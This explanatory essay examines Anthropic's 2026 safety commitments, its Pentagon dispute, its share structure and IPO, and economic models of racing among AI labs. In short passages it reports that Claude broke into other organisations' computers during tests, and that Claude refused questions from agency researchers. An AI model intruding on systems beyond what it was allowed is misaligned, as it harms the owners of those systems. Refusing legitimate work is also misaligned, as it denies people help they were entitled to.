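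Anthropic can reply that it had expected more help from governments by 2026 and had no reason to believe that its rivals would stop if it did. Even so, it had options between an open-ended pause and no promise at all. It could have promised to pause for a fixed number of weeks, which would have shortened its lead but kept it at the frontier. Williams and Freund suggest even less demanding promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

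### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. An appendix on competitors in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out when the company will delay a model. It applies to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up progress further.

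| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
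| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close behind or ahead, and at least one of them is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other rows. It also describes the most likely situation, since Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and the labs' safety practices differ widely.

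The definition of a highly capable model may soon matter. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), METR estimated that AI's contribution to research might account for 80% of the speedup. This is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition, although METR measured performance on well-specified tasks and Anthropic's definition covers AI capabilities as a whole. But even if Anthropic decided it had reached the threshold, it would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead or all its competitors were careful.

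Some of Anthropic's promises apply whatever its rivals do. It has promised to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, or better ones, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead with a model partly because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, it must explain that reasoning, and its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report. It has also published a list of safety goals, but says these are not "hard commitments".

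The later revisions were mixed. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause when the policy didn't require it, and by July it said it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, though the decision is still entirely Anthropic's. In July, it also stopped promising to show the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees will still see them, and the others will get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely, but the change means fewer employees can check its reasoning.

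### The dispute with the Pentagon

The same week Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it refused to lift two limits on military use of Claude. It wasn't opposed to military work in general. It says that in 2024 it became the first AI company to put frontier models on the American government's classified networks. The following year, it was one of four companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

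The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. It wouldn't let Claude control fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable and could endanger soldiers and civilians. It also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights. In an interview transcribed by Singju Post, Amodei said he had wanted a deal from the start, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted the exceptions "in any meaningful way".

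On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He formally did so on March 3 under two laws. The designations allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

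Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By May 1, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

Many people sided with Anthropic. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Harris and Cho also describe a surge in the use of Claude, but note that government contractors became more cautious about it.

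Anthropic sued over both designations. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California found one to be unlawful retaliation. But on September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges had evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths, and the majority found this fear reasonable. It held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

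Anthropic has challenged the ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that 17 former national security officials asked the court in October to reconsider it. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before formally making it, and warned that it would discourage other AI companies from setting safety limits. While the designation stands, contractors that use Claude for government work risk violating their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

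On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic doesn't allow customers to use its software for managing battles or developing weapons. Those restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic says it asked for. The military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, but Michael said it no longer used the model for "war activities".

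The contract was a small loss, since its maximum value of $200 million is little more than Anthropic earned in a day by the third quarter. The company had more to fear from losing customers who also work for the Pentagon, and Amodei says the dispute "could have seriously damaged the company's future". The publicity may have brought in more business than the dispute cost, but Anthropic's managers couldn't have counted on that in February, when the president and the defense secretary were threatening them. The refusal is therefore the best evidence that Anthropic will take a serious commercial risk for a principle.

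### The delay of late 2026

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model.) Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company was responding to "a higher standard of safety" rather than to any particular incident. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

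Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, and it would be half of a three-month lead over a rival. The delay probably cost Anthropic less in immediate sales, since it didn't affect any model already on the market. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they may have risen for other reasons.

Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against some sceptics' suggestion that the company had simply missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a moral choice. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus in October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model against theft, and companies can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus. But Anthropic also has a strong commercial interest in preventing theft, because a stolen model could help a competitor. The delay would be a more impressive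 sacrifice if most of it was for alignment, but outsiders can't tell how much of it was.

Anthropic took several other steps at about the same time:

- It is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
- It assesses the risks before each more powerful training run, and the employee responsible for its safety framework must sign off on the assessment.
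- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built locked-down computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work from teams that make models more capable and efficient, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The wait gives people time to study the model first, and safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is doing less than a quarter of what he considers appropriate for the whole industry. The shorter wait makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to use the extra weeks to catch up, but it also shows how much competition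 limits what Anthropic will do alone.

Critics who want AI development to stop thought Anthropic's steps were inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Anthropic had never said it was stopping, and Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

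### Which commitments held?

Anthropic has mostly kept its limits on who may use its current products and for what. It still blocks many biologists, refuses Chinese-controlled customers and excludes two military uses. These limits were costly, but Anthropic could roughly predict the costs and still sell to everyone else. Such limits also help it attract staff and customers who share its values.

The promises Anthropic withdrew were about models it hadn't built yet. Before it knew what keeping them would require, it promised to define its next safety level, to protect future models against theft by states, and to pause if it couldn't make them safe. It withdrew each promise as the time to keep it approached. Anthropic wrote the policy and could change it, so no outsider could hold the company to the original version.

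Competition also affected these two kinds of commitment differently. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, other labs took the work, but Anthropic could still improve its models and sell them elsewhere. If it had paused indefinitely, it might have fallen too far behind to recover. Anthropic accepted the argument that rivals would go ahead anyway as a reason to drop its pledge to pause, but not as a reason to agree to the Pentagon's terms.

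Anthropic has also been careful when no rule required it. In February 2026, the month it first had Mythos-class models, it removed references to cyber operations from its safety framework, but it still kept those models from the public for months because of their hacking capabilities. By November it had delayed its next model too, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. This record supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic sometimes gives up part of its lead. But it also means safety at Anthropic depends heavily on what its leaders think at the time. A rival deciding whether to slow down can't be sure Anthropic will do the same.

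Anthropic's leaders don't always choose the costly option. After Claude broke into other organisations' computers during tests, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of "misconfiguration" rather than evidence that the model had bad goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei has admitted the company could have handled it better. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, one that sets no binding rules for how it uses models internally. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

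Amodei's claim about lost revenue is also credible, but Anthropic's revenue still grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Its sacrifices have so far slowed its growth at most, and it is still a frontier lab. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced labs in different countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

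## Can a company's legal structure protect its mission from investors?

Because so much depends on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders, it matters whether investors can replace them or change their minds. Voting is the most direct way to do this. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, which hires and fires the chief executive. If a chief executive keeps holding back profitable models, shareholders can elect directors who will appoint someone else.

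A company can almost completely prevent investors from voting to change its mission by giving them shares with few votes or none. But investors who can't vote can still refuse to invest again. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which WIRED obtained, Amodei wrote that the implicit promise of money in later funding rounds could give investors "soft power". No legal document can remove that power, because nobody has to put money into a lab. A lab can only try to reduce it by needing less money from investors.

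Share prices put pressure on a lab more gradually. If its shares fall, the lab has to sell more of them to raise the same sum, and it has a harder time attracting recruits by paying them in shares. Special voting rights can stop a hostile bidder from buying the company cheaply, but they can't keep the share price from falling.

Employees who own shares also lose money when the price falls. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anyone who sold the full $2 million still owned at least $8 million of shares. A lab could avoid this conflict of interest by paying staff only in cash, but it would probably lose many of them to rivals.

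### What happened at OpenAI

While OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, its board had all the formal power, but the lab relied on donors, and Elon Musk was the most important one. In 2018, he proposed taking over OpenAI. His co-founders refused and he left, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* recounts. The co-founders kept control but had to find money elsewhere.

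In 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had no duty to increase investors' profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and a reported $10 billion in 2023, without getting a seat on the board.

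On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

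OpenAI's investors had no legal way to overrule its directors, so in that sense the structure worked. But much of the company's value lay in employees who could resign, and it relied on Microsoft for computing power. The directors could have kept legal control of the company but lost most of what made it valuable.

This doesn't prove that a safety-minded board will always lose. The directors gave staff very little explanation and complained about Altman's honesty as well as safety. If they had shown employees evidence that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model, more of them might have taken the board's side.

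In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI needed far more money by then, and the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could challenge the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

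OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors got the terms they wanted, which were ordinary shares with no cap on their profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control, as the attorneys general had wanted. It appoints all the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

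The Foundation may be less independent than this suggests. Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every director of the Foundation, which is supposed to restrain the company, also sits on the company's board.

Musk, who by then ran xAI, sued OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them. But a federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, and OpenAI kept its new structure.

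That September, Altman told Fortune that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2026, given growing concerns about AI safety. He may not have given up much, since OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027. A private lab doesn't have to explain a delayed model to public shareholders every quarter, but OpenAI still needs money from private investors, who can be just as demanding.

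### How Anthropic divides control

Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter when he worked there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He and his co-founders set up Anthropic as a company that could take investors' money from the start. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

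Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so someone harmed by a model can't sue on these grounds. The shareholders who sue must own 2% of a listed company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. The law therefore lets directors give up profit for safety but does little to make them do so.

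Anthropic's voting rules are its real protection against investors. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes of shares, listed in the table. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No fixed end date, but Anthropic can amend the arrangement |
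| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | Expires after a transition of 450 days if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days |
| E | Other employees | A few special matters | Expires with Class F |
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | The other 49.9% on most matters | No end date |
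| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that the founders needed the special share because they had split their holdings almost equally, leaving each with a small part of the company. They decide by majority how to cast its vote. Any four of the seven can therefore outvote every other shareholder, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could outvote everyone else.

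The founders will keep this power even if they give away all their ordinary shares. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders lose it, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size, and each director will serve for three years. Shareholders would then need several elections to replace all the directors they can vote for, and the trust would still choose the majority.

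Amazon and Google can't vote on most matters, but they have other ways to influence Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on cloud computing from Google and $110 billion on cloud computing from Amazon, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. A lab in that position will think carefully before upsetting either company.

### If a profitable model looked unsafe

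Suppose Anthropic trains a model that would earn $3 billion a month, but the company's safety team thinks the model might attack customers' computers. Amodei wants to wait until the team has fixed the model, but investors want him to release it now.

If Anthropic's investors disagreed with its CEO, Dario Amodei, over the safety of a model, they could complain publicly or sell their shares, but they couldn't vote him out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders have the deciding vote on the rest. Investors could sue, but they would probably lose, because the law lets directors consider the people the model might harm. Amodei would most likely get his way unless Anthropic urgently needed new funding or its staff started leaving for rivals.

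Suppose Amodei wants to release the model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss him directly. The trust also doesn't manage the company day to day, so it would have to persuade the directors to stop the release or replace him. If they refused, it could remove the directors it had elected and choose others. The founders' special share has no vote in those elections.

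Replacing directors would work only if the trustees learned of the danger early enough. Amodei could release the model in an afternoon, while the trustees might need weeks to find new directors. They would depend on Anthropic's staff, or on outside evaluators such as METR, to warn them.

Anthropic's founders might still be able to overrule the trust if employees join them, according to thezvi's reading of the company's filing. Employees get most of their special votes in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given up some of their financial interest in a release. This guards against greed, but it is less useful if founders and employees sincerely believe that the model is safe, or that a rival will soon release a worse one.

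At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee could veto the release, which is quicker than replacing directors. Investors couldn't legally overrule it. But employees could threaten to leave, as they did after the directors dismissed Altman, and the committee would know that most of those directors lost their seats.

### The case against these structures

Legal scholars usually object that people appointed to protect a company's mission will do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call these people "guardians" and describe the pressure on them from the company's need to raise money, please its business partners, and keep its founders and share-owning staff happy. No comparable group supports the guardians. They don't answer to the public they are meant to protect, and nobody can measure how well they protect it.

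Fried and Reiter of Harvard think the guardians of a company's mission can also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let independent directors overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever securities. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

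Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman partly because of safety concerns, and the company was left with Altman still in charge and fewer people who shared those concerns. Fried and Reiter are right about the result, but it's harder to know what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Altman might have replaced them anyway, and some of the safety researchers who later left might still have done so.

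When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could abolish its trust. Fried told Fortune that this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who know investors can dismiss them will avoid going too far. But the kill switch would also weaken the trust in a crisis, because investors have most reason to abolish it when a safety decision would cost them a lot of money. According to thezvi's account of the October filing, the founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trust, which protects it better from outside investors but leaves it exposed to the people it is supposed to oversee.

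Other critics doubt that the trustees know enough about the main danger, loss of control over AI. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted before the filing that only three trustees remained: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but loss of control less so. thezvi likewise considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

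The trustees also must act through directors who may have a financial interest in the company. Financial Express reports that Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, held a small number of shares, and that a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more in shares. Nasdaq normally requires the committee that nominates directors to be independent, but Anthropic used an exemption in the rules to put Daniela Amodei on it.

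In October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to delay its share sale until it had dealt with concerns about its safety, governance and pace of development. Anthropic went ahead with the sale the following month. Levine had little leverage because the city's pension funds had only $7 million invested in the company, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Anthropic's voting rules would have given even a much larger investor little more leverage.

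### Who restrains the founders?

The best defence of Anthropic's structure is that it lets managers do things most shareholders would forbid. The company warned investors that its decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. People who bought shares after reading this can hardly claim that a delay surprised them. The trustees don't need to understand every technical problem if they choose directors who will listen to people who do.

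But a rule that lets founders overrule shareholders who want more profit also lets them overrule shareholders who want more safety. Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over such concerns.

Anthropic's founders have their own motives, financial and otherwise. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* put Dario Amodei's fortune at $22.7 billion after the first day of trading, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost him roughly $2 billion on paper. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which should make money matter less to them, though the promise is voluntary. They may also want to make great discoveries, beat OpenAI or decide how the world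 uses AI, and giving away shares doesn't change those motives.

Voting rules also cannot protect a lab from its rivals. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause nine months before it had any public shareholders, citing competition as a reason. thezvi reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two labs would achieve much while other labs have none.

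The staff may change too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees and others who said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. If newer employees care more about the share price than the first ones did, the trust would have less staff support in a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

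### A lab with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, tried a different approach. In June 2024, he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence to build AI far more capable than people. They said this would be its first product and that the company would work on nothing else until it was finished. They hoped that having no customers or launch dates would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

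Having no product removes some pressures that no share structure can. A lab without a chatbot has no users to flatter and no reason to rush a launch because Google has announced one. But it also has no sales, so it relies even more on investors. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, and its investors presumably expect a return eventually. The company also has to compete for staff, and one of its founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in summer 2025.

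Sutskever became less certain about the plan. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time to build, and that letting people see powerful AI at work had value. According to Gioino, the company still had no guardians like Anthropic's or OpenAI's by 2026. Its freedom from commercial pressure therefore depends on whether Sutskever still wants it and investors keep funding it.

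## Does a safety-focused lab slow the race or speed it up?

Lab leaders who have little to fear from their investors can decide to develop AI more slowly. This gives everyone longer to learn how to control the next models if rival labs slow down too. If rivals carry on at the same pace, the careful lab falls behind and dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Some critics of Anthropic argue that it has sped up other labs simply by competing with them.

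### Why a racing lab won't wait

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated what one lab's restraint would achieve in a simplified race. The race begins when AI can do the engineering work in machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

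In this model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins.

Whether a lab would agree to finish a month later depends on five quantities:

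- *N* is the number of labs. Gan's main example has three.
- *r* is the value a lab loses by waiting a month for its profits, which Gan sets at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) is how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5.
- π (pi) is the prize as a share of what the whole industry would be worth if it survived. Gan sets it at 50%.
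- *V* is how much the total danger falls if all the labs take a month longer.

Gan adds up the risk in each month to get the total danger, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−*H*), so a total of 1.39, or 139%, means a 75% chance.

Suppose three labs are level and one slows down enough to finish a month late. That lab causes only a third of the danger, so the total falls by *V*/3. The lab loses 0.25% of its expected value by waiting for its money. Its chance of winning the prize also drops by a twentieth, from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Since the prize makes up half of the lab's expected value, it loses another 2.5%.

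Reducing the total danger by 2.75 percentage points makes the lab about 2.75% more likely to survive, which just compensates for these losses. The lab will therefore wait only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* has to be at least 8.25%. For any number of level labs, the condition is:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. In the example, ordinary impatience contributes 0.25 percentage points. The externality adds another 0.5, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger needs a reduction three times as large to make up for the same wait. Competition for the prize adds 7.5, for a total of about 8.3% a month.

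If a common rule delayed all three labs by a month, none would fall behind the others, and each would benefit from the whole reduction in danger. They would lose only the 0.25% from waiting, so they would accept the delay if *V* were at least 0.25%, whereas the threshold when they race is 33 times as high.

### What one lab can achieve alone

In the main example, racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capabilities, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The shared rule that suits the labs best would cut that figure to 0.06%, close to a complete halt, stretching the race to 69 months and lowering the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%. That limit is closer to the extra year or two Amodei has asked for.

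The table shows what happens if one lab restrains itself and its two rivals respond in whatever way suits them.

| Restrained lab's spending on capabilities | Each rival's spending | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow to that level | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

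In this model, one lab's restraint could lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, which is a very large reduction for a single company. But the lab would have to give up almost all its work on capabilities, and with it any chance of staying at the frontier. Anthropic's six-week delay is a much smaller step.

The rivals slow down a little because each now has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose in a catastrophe. They also have a reason to speed up, because their contest with each other is closer and a small lead matters more. In Gan's example, these effects cancel out if the first lab slows only slightly. If the prize were less valuable, a small slowdown would make the rivals speed up.

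A safety-focused lab might do more good by spreading safety research than by slowing down. If all three labs spent 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall to 54%, slightly lower than if one lab had practically left the race. Better techniques would help too. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would feel safer and race faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

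### How far to trust these numbers

The 75% risk and the 18-month race, like the figures in Gan's study of a single lab, come from the AI Futures Project's untested judgments. Gan also didn't measure κ, which represents how much a head start helps a lab. He chose the value that would make racing labs spend 50% of their computing on capabilities, so his finding that competition for the prize makes up most of the racing hurdle follows largely from his assumption about how hard labs race.

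Labs may race even harder than that. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), cites one frontier lab's accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If racing labs spent 75% on capabilities, the risk in the main example would rise to 79%.

The results change more if AI is less dangerous than Gan assumes. When he set the risk of a full-speed race at 25%, the common rule reduced it to 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are for AI in general, not a full-speed race. If the risk of a full-speed race is below about 12%, the model can't explain why labs would spend as little as 50% on capabilities, because impatience and the externality alone would make them spend more.

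Gan also tried to separate the effect of competition for the prize from the effect of labs ignoring the harm they do to each other. If a full-speed race carries a 75% risk, removing competition first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs already take account of all the danger they cause, removing competition closes only the last 39%. The order matters because each problem makes the other worse. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if a full-speed race carries a 25% risk.

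The model leaves out the revenue that labs earn during the race. Revenue could make waiting harder, because a slower lab loses sales, or easier, because a lab with good sales can afford to wait. The model also holds each lab's spending on capabilities constant, so a lab can't respond when a rival pulls ahead or has an accident. The common rule serves only the labs' interests, not those of the other people a catastrophe would kill or of patients who would benefit from faster progress.

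In other recent models, competition also makes labs hurry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. According to Gan, they found that the industry as a whole puts more into speed when it has more firms. In Gan's own model, each new lab brings its own computing power, so the total grows.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, gives more reason to hope for restraint. It describes two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a limit of safe capability that rises over time. In Gan's summary, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and it's harder for them to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. If real labs behave this way, a safety-focused lab could help by convincing its rivals that the danger is serious and by letting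 outsiders see what its own models can do.

### How a careful lab could speed up its rivals

The first argument against safety-focused labs is that several groups have set out to make AI safer, and each has added a strong competitor to the race. DeepMind started in 2010, and its co-founder Shane Legg soon afterwards called AI his number one risk for the century. Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic split from OpenAI in 2021.

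In Gan's model, two labs would each spend 11% of their computing on capabilities, and the risk would be 53%. A third lab raises the risk to 75%, and a fourth to 81%. If a lab joins a two-way race and then nearly stops, the risk falls to 57% rather than back to 53%, because its two rivals still race harder than they would have without it. However, Gan assumes that all the labs are equally careful, so the model doesn't cover a newcomer that teaches the others to be safer.

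An episode from 2022 suggests that a lab can speed up its rivals even while holding back its own product. Anthropic had decided not to release its first version of Claude. But *The Atlantic* reported a year later that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's managers then told staff to launch one within weeks. That chatbot, ChatGPT, made Google and others hurry too. OpenAI had other reasons to launch, including the hope of learning from users, and might have launched a few months later anyway.

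A safety-focused lab can also recruit people who would refuse to work for an ordinary AI company. This may be good if they spend their careers on alignment. But Anthropic also needs people to make its models more capable, and its reputation for safety makes that work easier to justify.

*Anthropic delenda est*, by Holly Elmore with input from Alvaro Cuba, argues that Anthropic does the same harm as every company trying to build superintelligence, and has also popularised the premature idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, considers Anthropic the most insidious AI company for that reason. Her argument is plausible but hard to test. Governments and investors had plenty of reasons to support AI without Anthropic's reassurance, and Anthropic has also told them more about the dangers than most of its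 competitors have.

### Resignations and the MisAnthropic Statement

People inside and outside Anthropic made similar criticisms in autumn 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* recounts that the reply that shocked people most came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that staff there really do believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

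In reply to Coxon, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy as a guide to when it should slow down. But by then the policy required a delay only if Anthropic was clearly ahead or if all its close rivals were careful too.

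Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, as noted in Zvi's *AI #195*, so he seems to have had little financial interest in the outcome. He knew how Anthropic worked, but we can't tell from his resignation how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved if Anthropic hadn't existed.

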